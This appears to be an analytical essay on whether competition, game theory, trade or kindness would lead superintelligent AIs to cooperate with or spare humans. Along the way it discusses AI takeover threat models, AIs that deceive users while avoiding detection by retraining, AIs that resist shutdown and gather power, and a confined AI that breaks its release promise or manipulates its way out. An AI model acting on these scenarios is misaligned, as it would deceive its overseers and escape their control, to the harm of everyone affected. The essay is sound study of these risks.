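An AI might first learn that a paperclip is a bent piece of wire that holds sheets of paper together. As its physics improves and it comes to describe the world in terms of particles and fields, it has to keep translating its goal into the new terms. It has to decide whether a loop of wire a few atoms wide counts as a paperclip, or whether anything does once there is no paper left. According to the essay, the AI must also keep wanting paperclips after it learns that this goal was an accident of its training, refuse changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable, and fend off rivals that have none of these burdens.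 The essay calls these burdens an "alignment tax" and says that agents with them may lose in a ruthless race.

The essay also argues from biology that intelligence helps an animal adapt to many ways of life, whereas a claw helps it in one. Selection would therefore favour intelligence first as a means, and later favour agents that had come to want it for its own sake.

This idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Land. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes a post in which Land opposes the view that values are "transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that they are separate from it and direct it. Land's opponents accept that most advanced AIs would seek resources and self-preservation, but only as instrumental goals. Land thinks agents end up wanting these things for their own sake. As agents become more intelligent, he expects their goals to shift towards the pursuit of more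 intelligence, which would trace a diagonal on the graph that gives the orthogonality thesis its name.

Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis, published in 2024, is a weaker claim. Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an agent's values and beliefs are entangled, because agents state their values in concepts and learning changes those concepts. Suppose someone wants to protect all fish and thinks that whales are fish. When she learns that whales are mammals, she could extend her concern to all sea animals or stop caring about whales. Her values have to change, but the biological facts don't determine how. Taylor therefore denies that intelligence and values are independent, but she doesn't predict that all intelligent agents will end up with the same values. The essay accepts her point and adds Land's claim about where the changes lead.

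They lead to neither kindness nor a goal like making paperclips. The essay allows that a superintelligence might be cold and indifferent to human survival, and its author told a commenter that he was not arguing that peaceful coexistence is likely. So even if Land is right, his argument doesn't support the hope for society-like goals. An agent that valued only intelligence would keep a society of separate minds or merge them into one, depending on which produced more intelligence.

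### Whether a narrow goal is a handicap

Several commenters on the essay thought it argued against a claim nobody had made, since the orthogonality thesis is about which agents someone could design. One said it was "trivially false" that any goal is as likely as any other to emerge when someone grows minds in a competitive environment, and that even the strong form of the thesis does not include this claim. The essay's argument is therefore better read as a forecast, one that could still be right, than as a refutation of the thesis.

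The main objection to the forecast is that a paperclip AI can use intelligence as a means with almost no extra effort. To build a power station, an AI must make sure that the station will run its computers, that the computers will help it design factories, and that the factories will work. Any competent planner has to keep the steps in such a plan from interfering with one another. Checking that the plan ends in paperclips adds one more step. An AI that values intelligence must make the same plan and also check that it ends in what the AI wants.

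The essay concedes that a paperclip AI could do science and hoard computing power "for now", but replies that this does not settle which kind of agent would last as its concepts changed. This reply would be stronger if "intelligence" were easier to translate into new concepts than "paperclip", but it may well be harder. One commenter pointed out that there are endlessly many ways to become more intelligent. An AI might become faster, or better at geometry, or better at predicting other minds, and as its understanding grew it would have to keep deciding which of these counted. Both kinds of agent would then have the problem of translating their goals.

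Suppose, though, that a narrow goal slightly slows growth, so that paperclip AIs grow by 1.98 per cent per period while AIs that value intelligence grow by 2 per cent. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would now take about 35,000 periods instead of 700. Growth cannot continue for that long. If each type started with a single agent, the faster type would reach 10⁸⁰ members, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe, after about 9,300 periods, and paperclip AIs would still make up about one agent in seven. A small handicap would therefore not eliminate them while there was room to grow. They could still be eliminated in the fight over territory afterwards, but they might fight just as well as the other AIs.

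A larger difference could come from an AI using resources on its goal instead of on growth. An AI that turns a tenth of its steel into paperclips has less left for factories, so it grows more slowly than one that reinvests everything. But a patient paperclip AI would foresee this, and could reinvest everything while it had rivals and start making paperclips when the competition was over. Selection would then favour patient agents, whatever their goals.

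The essay also calls it odd that an AI could be clever enough to win yet never notice that its goal is left over from training. A commenter replied that the AI would notice but not care. Few people love their children less because they know that this love came from evolution.

Other commenters doubted that selection favours high intelligence. Thinking uses energy, so selection also works against being cleverer than the situation requires. One commenter pointed to ants, which succeed by being closely adapted to their surroundings, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, quickly changing AIs might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The essay's author replied that ants are not competing with humans for control of the world, and that if they were, humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. That reply may work for ants, but it is less convincing for microbes.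 Humans are far more intelligent than any germ and have fought infectious diseases for centuries, yet smallpox is the only human disease they have eradicated.

The essay lists findings that would count against it, for example that increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets even when their concepts change greatly, or that agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments. These are useful tests, but the essay reports no experiments that run them. Its forecast depends on a burden that nobody has measured and that may be the same for both sides.

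### Sharing and cheating

Competition might instead affect how agents treat each other. In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2026) expects competition to make AIs more cooperative. He argues that morality evolved as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, and that AIs that met the conditions for evolution would face the same pressure to cooperate.

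He imagines four equally good foragers, two from a group that shares food and two from a group that does not. By luck, one forager in each group comes home with a large haul and the other with nothing. The lucky sharer feeds her companion and both live, while the lucky non-sharer eats alone and her companion starves. Later the luck reverses, and both of the foragers who had large hauls find nothing. The non-sharer dies, but the sharer gets food from the companion she saved. Such luck matters in real life. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, hunters of large game succeeded on average once in every 37 days of hunting in the wet season.

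Someone with a large haul loses little by sharing because of diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit adds less benefit than the one before. Vallstrom uses a stricter definition, under which a benefit has diminishing returns if it eventually grows no faster than every root of the resources spent, including the square root, the cube root and the hundredth root. The logarithm meets this definition. If benefit is the natural logarithm of wealth, someone with 100 units who gives away 10 loses about 0.1 units of benefit, while someone who goes from 1 unit to 11 gains about 2.4. Vallstrom therefore predicts that cooperation will increase as wealth and safety do.

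He cites many findings about people in support, but they are mixed. In one study, wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. However, in experiments where one player divides a sum and the other cannot refuse, the first player gives away a smaller share when the sum is larger.

His argument is harder to apply to AIs, because an agent's goal determines whether its returns diminish. A person with a thousand houses gains little from another, but a paperclip AI with a thousand tonnes of steel can make as many paperclips from the next tonne as from the first. The same is true of an AI that spreads by copying itself, as long as each copy needs the same amount of hardware. Selection would favour contented AIs with modest needs only if extra resources no longer helped an AI to survive or spread.

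A single old civilisation could colonise the Milky Way in about half a million years if its probes travelled at a tenth of the speed of light and lost little time at each stop. Yet astronomers have found no sign of one, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. Vallstrom sees this as possible evidence about how AIs behave, suggesting that old societies and their AIs exist but have no reason to take over whole galaxies. Astronomers would also see no sign of such societies if none had ever arisen, so the evidence is weak unless we already have good reason to think they exist.

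Hendrycks reaches the opposite conclusion about selection. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. A gene for killing rivals' cubs would spread at the expense of a gene for kindness to all cubs, even though no lion is trying to spread its genes.

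For AIs, Hendrycks gives the example of two companies, one whose AI agent follows the rule "never break the law" and one whose agent follows "don't get caught breaking the law". The agent with the weaker rule has every option the other has, plus some more that it uses only when they help. It will therefore tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks expects the same process to favour AIs that are hard to switch off, that gather power, or that merely appear useful to their owners. This could happen quickly: if a generation of AIs lasted an hour, the 700 periods in the earlier example would take about a month.

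These two predictions differ partly because they make different assumptions about who deals with whom. Vallstrom's sharers share only with each other. If a non-sharer could join them, take food on bad days and keep all her own on good days, she would do better than any of them, and her type would spread until few sharers were left to exploit. Hendrycks has this situation in mind when he cites the biologist John Maynard Smith's point that agents reliably evolve to exploit generosity. Which prediction holds depends on whether sharers can recognise and exclude cheats, or meet them often enough to retaliate.

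Hendrycks and Vallstrom could both be right about different relationships. Hendrycks is mainly concerned with how AIs would treat humans. A forager feeds her companion because the companion may feed her later, but AIs that shared reliably with each other might still have no such reason to share with people. Hendrycks allows that AIs may at first value humans for the variety they add to a group's decisions, because varied groups often judge better than single experts. But once AIs think better than people in every respect, he argues, adding humans to the group would be like adding toddlers to a jury. Vallstrom himself says that an AI's solution to a problem of cooperation could be "more discerning and complex" than a biological one, and a more discerning AI might well notice that humans had little to offer in return.

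### Whether people or the wild do the selecting

In *The Selfish Machine*, an essay summarising a paper he wrote with the philosopher Simon Friederich, Boudry (2025) argues against Hendrycks that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness. Lions evolved under blind selection, with no one choosing which of them should breed, whereas people choose which AIs to build and sell. Boudry accepts that AIs meet Lewontin's three conditions, but so do dogs, and most dogs are friendly because breeders have stopped the aggressive ones from breeding.

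Biologists count an animal as domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by that standard AIs are domesticated too. When a chatbot encourages suicide or insults its users, its maker hurries to fix it. Boudry adds that fierce competition between companies need not produce dangerous products. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines they consider unsafe. He argues that even rival states have no use for an AI that would turn on its makers.

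The Price equation, which Hendrycks mentions as a general description of evolution, shows how the two sides fit together. In one form it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

where z is some trait, Δz̄ is the change in its average over a generation, and w is an individual's number of successors relative to the average. The first term measures how far individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second measures how far successors differ from the individuals they came from, and this is where retraining by developers comes in.

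Suppose half of all AIs deceive their users when it benefits them, and that deceptive AIs have 1.1 successors for every 0.9 that honest ones have. Selection alone would raise the deceptive share from 50 to 55 per cent in one generation. If developers find and retrain one in five of the deceptive successors, the share falls to 44 per cent. If they find only one in twenty, it rises to about 52 per cent. They have to correct at least one in eleven to stop deception from spreading. So whether AIs become tamer or wilder depends both on whether people are in charge and on how many bad traits they can find.

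Deception may be hard to find. In a passage that Boudry quotes for another purpose, Darwin wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A breeder can see a dog bite, but an AI that deceives people successfully looks just like an honest one. If developers removed only the deceptions they noticed, they would be selecting partly for honesty and partly for skill at hiding deception. Tools that reveal an AI's internal workings could help by making more of its traits visible.

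Buyers may also want traits that harm other people. Airline passengers want safe aircraft because they are on board, but the owner of an AI that cheats competitors or misleads regulators may profit from the deception. Boudry notes that people have bred some dogs to be aggressive towards other animals but not towards their guardians. AIs could be similar, loyal to their owners and ruthless towards everyone else. Such AIs would not have society-like goals, even if they never rebelled in the way Hendrycks fears.

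Boudry does agree with Hendrycks that the results could be very dangerous if people ever let superintelligent AIs compete in a truly Darwinian environment, where the most ruthless survive and reproduce. In early 2025 he saw no sign of this, and pointed out that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by itself. AI systems have since taken on a growing share of the work of building their successors, though people still decide which models to release. Boudry's reassurance weakens as people delegate more control over how AIs reproduce.

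### An agent with no rivals

All these forecasts assume that competition continues. A singleton, in Bostrom's sense, has no rivals that could challenge it, so nothing would select between its goals and those of others. A paperclip AI would have to win only once and then stop any competitor from arising, rather than win every contest for a billion years. Hendrycks accepts the general point, noting that worldwide coordination could thwart selection by preventing competitive struggles.

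*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats this as the strongest objection to its case. It replies that a singleton would still have to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its own descendants, all of which require intelligence. In the comments, its author compared singletons to Rome and the British Empire, which dominated their worlds and then decayed. He argued that a singleton would either keep growing more intelligent or stagnate and break up, after which selection would resume among its parts.

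The reply shows that a singleton would need intelligence, but not that it would come to value intelligence for its own sake. A paperclip AI that ruled the solar system could use a vast intelligence to guard its factories and still want only paperclips. The comparison with empires is also weak. Rome and Britain had foreign rivals, and they were made up of people who had their own ambitions and whose children did not inherit the emperor's aims. A singleton could run on copies of one program and compare them with each other.

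Copying errors could still start a new round of selection inside a singleton. Suppose it makes a million copies of its controlling program every year, and its checks miss an altered goal in one copy in a trillion. Over a billion years it should expect about a thousand such copies, and any that spread faster than the rest could become a rival. If a second, independent check missed only one in a million of those, the expected number would fall to 0.001. Preventing this kind of drift looks like an engineering problem that a superintelligence could solve.

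Comparing copies would not prevent the kind of change Taylor describes. If the singleton's concepts changed, every copy might reinterpret "paperclip" in the same way at the same time, and the copies would still match. Selection would not have caused this change in the goal, because it can only act on differences between copies. So there is no reason to expect the new goal to be cooperation, more intelligence, or anything else in particular.

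The effect of selection therefore depends on how soon a singleton forms. If many AIs compete for thousands of generations first, selection has time to shape the winner's goals, but an AI that pulls ahead within a few generations will take over with roughly the goal its training gave it.

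## When cooperation pays, and when it stops paying

Until one AI pulls ahead of all the others, even a paperclip AI has rivals it cannot remove. It may get more paperclips by keeping its agreements with them than by breaking those agreements. Game theory gives fairly exact conditions for when this is true and when the reason to cooperate disappears.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that hoped to apply game theory to nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker added the name and the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

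Suppose two AIs have agreed to share their surplus electricity, and each decides every day whether to share or cheat. If both share, each gets a reward, R, of 3. If one cheats while the other shares, the cheat gets the temptation payoff, T, of 5, and the other gets 0. If both cheat, each gets the punishment payoff, P, of 1. In a single round, an AI gets more by cheating whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Two AIs that reason this way will both cheat and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by sharing.

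If the game continues, each AI can make its behaviour depend on what the other has done. Suppose each shares until the other cheats, and from then on always cheats. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight an AI gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. It may be below 1 because the AI is impatient, or because there may be no next round. The two options are then worth:

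- sharing for ever: R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)
- cheating now: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Sharing is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. For an AI with δ = 0.9, sharing is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14, so it shares. For an AI with δ = 0.3, sharing is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4, so it cheats.

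The reason to share depends on the AIs not knowing which round is the last. If both know, neither has a reason to share in that round, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Since both then expect cheating in the last round whatever they do, neither has a reason to share in the round before it, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) note in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that people nevertheless seem to cooperate in long games with a fixed end. One explanation is that each player suspects the other may not be fully rational, which makes a reputation for cooperating worth keeping. If an AI expected to be beyond human retaliation by a certain date, that date would be its last round, and people who knew the date would have reason to stop trusting it well before then.

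In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated game against each other. Tit for Tat, which shares in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, won both. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) restored the surviving programs and ran them again. Tit for Tat still won, partly because the other original entrants suited it especially well. Successful programs tended to cooperate, respond to cheating and forgive. Playing Tit for Tat doesn't require caring about the other player, so a paperclip AI could do it too.

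### Stable arrangements that are bad for someone

Patience makes many other arrangements stable too. Game theorists call a set of strategies an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. According to the folk theorem, players who are patient enough can sustain any feasible set of average payoffs in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. Fudenberg and Maskin proved this for two-player games even when the players discount the future and carry out threats only when doing so is in their interest. With more players, the result needs an extra condition.

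Suppose both AIs share in odd rounds, but in even rounds A cheats while B shares. A averages 4 per round and B averages 1.5. B accepts this because if B ever cheats, A will cheat in every later round, and B will then get only 1 per round. This arrangement is stable if both AIs give the future a weight of about 0.85 or more. It is also stable for both AIs to cheat in every round, however much weight they give the future. The theorem gives no reason to expect the fair arrangement over either of these.

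In this game, the others can force a player's payoff no lower than 1, but in the real world the limit depends on what they can do. If a superintelligence could kill everyone, an equilibrium could include almost any treatment of people, because almost any treatment would be better for them than being killed. The theorem also gives no protection to outsiders, such as people living on land that two AIs have agreed to divide between them.

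### When one side is stronger

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players have the same power to hurt each other. Suppose instead that a stronger and a weaker AI together produce 100 units of output per period. If they cooperate, the stronger AI gets 60 units and the weaker one gets 40. Fighting destroys 20 units, and the winner takes the remaining 80. If the stronger AI wins with probability p, it gets 80p units on average from a fight, which is more than 60 when p exceeds 75 per cent.

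The weaker side could respond by offering better terms. If p is 90 per cent, the stronger side expects 72 from a fight and the weaker side expects 8, so both would prefer any peace that gave the stronger side between 72 and 92. Such a deal always exists because fighting always wastes something, so it is puzzling that wars happen at all. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* warns against concluding that very capable AIs would never fight. Each side has to choose its strategy while still unsure about the other, and two sensible choices can lead to a war that leaves both worse off than some deal would have.

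The deals also get worse for the weaker side as the gap in power grows. The most it can keep without making war attractive to the stronger side is 100 − 80p. That is 60 when each side has an even chance of winning, 40 when the stronger side has a 75 per cent chance, and 20 when the stronger side is certain to win. The remaining 20 is the damage a war would do, so an AI that could win without breaking anything would have no reason to leave even that much, unless defeating the weaker side also meant losing its skills.

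Patience supports cooperation between equals, but it can make war more attractive to the stronger side when power is unequal. Suppose a war lasts one period and the winner then keeps all 100 units in every later period. To the stronger side, peace is worth 60/(1 − δ) and war is worth p(80 + 20δ)/(1 − δ), so war is the better choice once p exceeds 60/(80 + 20δ). The threshold is still 75 per cent for an AI that ignores the future, but it falls to about 61 per cent if δ is 0.9. A patient AI with a moderate advantage therefore has more reason to attempt conquest than an impatient one.

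Weaker agents can sometimes restrain a strong one by avoiding it. Foley, Smead and Riedl (2021), in *Avoiding the bullies*, modelled agents that choose their partners and whose power depends on their accumulated payoffs. Good collaborators became popular and powerful, then turned aggressive, and lost their power when others stopped dealing with them. Cooperation survived in the population as a whole, and no lasting inequality developed. Both features of the model were necessary, because agents that could not choose their partners could not isolate a bully, and a bully whose power did not depend on payoffs kept it even in isolation.

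Bullies in this model need other agents, but an AI with its own mines, factories and power stations might lose nothing if people refused to deal with it. Dominant AI agents also don't reliably restrain themselves. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) found that language models sharing a resource divided it less equally once one of them was dominant.

### What trade protects

A much weaker party may still have something worth buying. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hotdogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works for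 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. They could instead trade, with Freedonia making 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania making 45 hotdogs, and Freedonia swapping 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. Each country still ends up with 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, but Freedonia works for only 25 hours and Sylvania for 45.

Sylvania and Freedonia both gain from trade because Sylvania gives up only 1.5 buns for each hotdog it makes, whereas Freedonia gives up 2.25. Economists call this Sylvania's comparative advantage in hotdogs. Some people infer that humans will always be able to sell something to AIs, however much better the AIs are at everything.

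Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic, but points out that it assumes both countries go on existing. Sylvania has land as well as labour. If Freedonia could seize the land and produce more with it than Sylvania's hotdogs are worth, it would do better to invade. Leaving aside any kindness, trade protects the weaker party only while

value of trading with it > value of its resources to the stronger party − cost of taking them

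European settlers could have grown richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans. But the land was often worth more to them than the trade.

Sunlight is one resource that people would have to keep. A superintelligence might surround the Sun with solar collectors, and leaving a gap to light the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay. Someone could sell him a biscuit for $77 only if he wanted it and could not get it for less elsewhere.

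*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* identifies the missing assumption more exactly. Ricardo's model compares trading with being left alone, so it applies to parties that own themselves and can refuse a deal. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still do best by having each country make what it was comparatively good at, but the Portuguese might get nothing for their work. Horses could never refuse to work for their owners, so the theory did not imply that they would benefit. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* similarly argues that an AI would trade with people if guarantees already protected them, but that the prospect of trade would not itself make them safer.

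Even if laws protect people, wages might still be too low to live on, because the theory of comparative advantage leaves open how the two sides divide the gains, as Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* points out. In Yudkowsky's example, any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog benefits both countries, but at the lower end almost all the benefit goes to Freedonia. If a machine could use the energy that keeps a worker alive to do ten times as much work, an employer would have no commercial reason to pay the worker enough to buy that energy.

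*AGI will not make labor worthless* is more hopeful. It argues that humans are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, and that AI owners will spend some of their profits on things humans can produce. It concedes that this argument is plausible and supported by history, but not mathematically proven. The argument also depends on humans continuing to own the AIs. A superintelligence would respect that ownership only if something made it do so or if it cared about human property rights.

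### Bargaining with an AI before its release

Another hope comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Under some theories, which advocates call logical decision theories, an ideal agent would cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma if its opponent reasoned the same way, because the two would then make the same choice. Some people have suggested that a paperclip AI following such a theory would leave humanity a few stars.

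Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks they misunderstand the theory. Such an AI would cooperate only when that got it more paperclips. If its opponent were a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, the AI would cheat, because the rock would do the same thing either way. Another agent can get the AI to cooperate only by responding to what the AI is going to do.

Suppose that people have confined a paperclip AI and offer to release it if it promises them half the universe. Let h be the chance that they release an AI that would keep the promise, and t the chance that they release one that would break it. An AI that would keep the promise gets an average of h/2 of the universe, and one that would break it gets an average of t, so keeping the promise is better for the AI only if h is more than twice t. If people cannot tell them apart, h equals t and the AI does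 better by breaking the promise.

People could ask for less. If they wanted only a millionth of the universe, an AI would do better by being honest as long as h was greater than t by about one part in a million. People could probably do slightly better than chance at picking out honest AIs. Soares replies that what matters is whether their decision about this particular AI depended on what it would later do, not whether they can beat chance. Once free, a superintelligence could study how they had made the decision, and could become almost certain that they had based it on something unrelated to what it would later do.

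He also doubts that the bargain would be useful. Anyone who understood an AI well enough to check that it would keep such a promise could probably build one that wanted to help in the first place. He expects a real superintelligence would trick or manipulate its way out. An alien civilisation might later pay it for records of human minds, but the people would already be dead.

### Whether a little kindness would be enough

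So far, people have mattered to the AI only as trading partners or obstacles. An AI that cared about them at all might spare them even when it would gain more by not doing so. On the page *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky write that they do care about those values, and that their own are "broad cosmopolitan values". But Soares argues that an AI would not acquire such values automatically. An AI could have goals much more complicated than making paperclips and still place no value on any other mind.

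Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agrees that they do not arise automatically. He disputes the further claim that an AI would almost certainly care so little about people that it would kill them all to use their atoms. By "kindness" he means a willingness to help whatever weak agents exist to get what they want. People kill cows when they gain from it, but he thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on the preferences of weaker creatures.

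A far smaller share might be enough for humanity to survive. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, roughly twenty times the power that people now use. Leaving the Earth in natural sunlight would take a larger share, but still only about 450 trillionths.

Christiano has several reasons for thinking that an AI might be kind enough to spare people. If its preferences are a jumble of many parts, at least one of them is more likely to be kind. Giving away a trillionth of what it has would hardly hurt an AI's ability to compete. Developers also train AIs to imitate people and reward them for appearing kind, and Christiano sees no reason why this should be less likely to produce kindness than whatever produced it in humans. He rejects the objection that people are taking one of their own quirks and expecting to find it everywhere. That objection would be fair against someone who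 expected AIs to like art because humans do, but any species that built a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI would be kind to it, so the question is not peculiar to humans.

A slightly kind AI might still not spare humanity, depending on how it combines its goals. Suppose it scores a future at 1 point if all the Sun's energy goes into paperclips, subtracts points in proportion to any energy used for something else, and adds w points if humanity survives. If survival takes a share c of the energy, the AI spares humanity when w is greater than c. For the Earth's sunlight, c is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a w of one billionth would be enough. But if the AI instead values each happy person separately, and always slightly less than the paperclips it could make with the same energy, it would keep nobody alive. Christiano's argument therefore works only if a small share of the energy is enough to largely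 satisfy the AI's kindness.

Soares accepts that a trillionth of an AI's resources, spent in exactly the right way, could well give people an enjoyable future, but he doubts that an AI with some concern for weak agents would spend it that way. It might grant every wish, in which case only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. He asks what it would do for a baby, whose present wishes do not include growing up. He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guesses that if humans met a young alien civilisation, they would try to teach the aliens the meaning of friendship rather than simply give them what they wanted.

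Needing few resources does not protect humanity if the AI would rather use them for something else. In the example above, an AI that gains w from humanity as it is might gain a little more from an altered humanity that needs the same resources. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the same website, illustrates this with conservation. Even people who love nature might remove mosquitoes that kill children, or parasites that cause agony, if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly make some changes first.

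Christiano thinks this makes ordinary decency sound harder than it is. When people try to help a creature and find that it hates the help, they usually try something else. They don't need a complete theory of its true interests to avoid killing it. *Being nicer than Clippy* also argues that niceness includes how an agent relates to others whose values differ from its own, as well as what it does with spare matter and energy. An AI that respected other agents' boundaries might never choose to create humans, but it would leave existing ones alone and have less reason to improve them.

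Soares shifted slightly during this exchange, coming to think there was at least a one in a thousand chance that a badly built AI would keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them. A commenter raised a worse possibility, that an AI with a trillionth of kindness might also have a trillionth of cruelty. Christiano replied that he was arguing only against complete indifference. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

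His argument makes it hard to justify near-certainty that everyone would die, since the only highly intelligent species observed so far has some concern for the weak. But one example cannot show whether such concern is common among intelligent minds, and people would have to rely on the AI's concern after losing any power to correct it.

### How a means could become an end

An AI that values cooperation will continue to cooperate even when it could gain by stopping. Humans seem to have come to value cooperation at least partly because it was useful. Friends helped people's ancestors survive, yet few people drop a friend who can no longer help them.

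Something similar may have happened with horses. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* suggested that horses' past usefulness shaped human values, so that people now ride for pleasure. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares agrees that the remaining horses still exist because some people care about them. He adds that nobody yet knows how to make an AI care about humans in that way.

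The effort of calculating when to betray may explain part of the change. Suppose betrayal beats cooperation in only one encounter in a hundred, by 2 points. An agent that always cooperates loses an average of 0.02 points per encounter compared with one that betrays at exactly the right moments. If the time, energy and mistakes involved in finding those moments lose an agent more than 0.02 points per encounter, it would do better to cooperate without calculating. Human ancestors could not work out the return on every act of help, so selection could favour those who felt loyal. A superintelligence could work it out with almost no effort, so it would not need loyalty as a short cut.

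However, the AI might have acquired its loyalty earlier. For a time during training, an AI may be no better than people at judging when betrayal will benefit it. If it came to value cooperation then, it would later have Bostrom's general reason to protect its goals from change. Christiano finds one objection to this comparison with humans compelling: evolution shaped people mostly while they were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. He thinks the objection matters only if kindness lowers the AI's score in training. If kindness often lowers the score, enough training will remove it.

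The result therefore depends on what happens in training when an AI could gain by betraying a partner. If such cases never arise, an AI that values cooperation and one that merely finds it useful behave identically and earn the same reward, so training cannot favour either. If the AI sometimes betrays a partner and the graders fail to notice, training strengthens its habit of calculating whether to cooperate. If graders set up tempting opportunities and penalise every betrayal, they favour an AI that values cooperation, but also one that has learned to suspect a test.

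An agent might also deliberately make keeping its commitments a final goal, as Bostrom suggested, so that others would agree to deal with it. But it would have no reason to make the new goal broader than its partners demanded, so if those partners were other AIs, it might remain free to break its word to people.

Even if an agent comes to value its former helpers for their own sake, it may keep only some of them. According to another commenter on the horse essay, the United States had about 20 million horses in 1912 but only 4.5 million by 1959, when cars and tractors had taken over most of their work.

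## Arguments for cooperation on a cosmic scale

Trade protects a partner only while the partner is useful, and most agents in a large universe could never trade with each other. Some writers still expect cooperation to spread across the cosmos, based on the slowness of signals, the history of life, or the idea that similar minds make similar choices.

### Why an expanding AI would need many minds

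*Paperclips can't fight back*, an essay from 2026, argues from distance:

1. An AI that spreads through space cannot know in advance what threats it will meet, or where.
2. Only flexible intelligence can deal with a threat that nobody foresaw.
3. Some threats develop faster than a distant headquarters could respond.
4. The AI therefore has to place flexible intelligence near everything it wants to protect.
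5. Minds that cannot consult each other in time have to make their own decisions, which makes them separate individuals.

The essay concludes that competent pursuit of many different goals, including making paperclips, would fill the universe with distinct and varied minds.

A signal can travel between any two places on Earth in less than 0.1 seconds, so a single controller could run defences for the whole planet. But a reply from the nearest star takes more than 8 years, and one from the other side of the galaxy takes about 200,000 years. No invention is likely to shorten these delays, because nothing travels faster than light.

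Signal delays already matter to financial firms, which pay to keep their computers close to an exchange because a rival with a shorter cable would trade first. Even over these short distances, delays can leave two computers with conflicting records of whether a sale has happened. Minds in different star systems would disagree about far more. They would also face different conditions, and the essay predicts that a group that adapted each mind to its own surroundings would outcompete one that equipped every mind for all of them.

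The number of minds needed depends on how quickly threats develop. If every threat took at least a thousand years to do any damage, one mind could guard everything within 500 light-years, which is more than a million stars. If some threats took only a year, every star would need its own guard. A rival's probes would often give plenty of warning, because they cannot travel faster than light. Probes launched from ten light-years away at a tenth of the speed of light would take 100 years to arrive, but the light from their launch would arrive after 10. The argument therefore relies mainly on threats that give no warning. The essay's example is a scenario from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in which tiny machines spread secretly through space and wait for a signal to attack.

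The AI would also limit its defences. If it expected threats to destroy 5 per cent of its paperclips, it would have no reason to use more than about 5 per cent of its matter for defence. According to the essay, however, how the AI divided its matter between minds and everything else would depend on how quickly it needed to respond.

### What the guards would want

Distant minds can share a goal even when signals travel too slowly for them to make decisions together. A paperclip AI could build a million guards that all wanted paperclips and let each decide how to protect the paperclips.

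When a commenter objected that the minds would all serve the original goal, the essay's author asked why that should count against them, since evolution also had a "goal" that most people don't share, yet it produced people, and people matter. The essay also notes that any two humans share over 99.5 per cent of their DNA, and that identical twins are two individuals even if they would answer every question about their values in the same way. This is a good reason to call the guards individuals, but not to think they would value one another. A guard that wanted only paperclips would sacrifice its neighbour whenever that saved more paperclips than the neighbour could. And an AI that designed its guards could check them for other interests before switching them on, which evolution never could.

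Another commenter pointed out that keeping the guards loyal would be difficult. The AI would have to solve the alignment problem for its own offspring, "in a way durable against every unexpected circumstance". If it succeeded, the guards would pursue the goal of making paperclips for ever. Otherwise their goals would drift, and after 100,000 years out of contact they might want almost anything. They might value their own lives and those of their neighbours, or fight over territory. An AI that foresaw this could build fewer guards, or simpler ones, and accept some losses.

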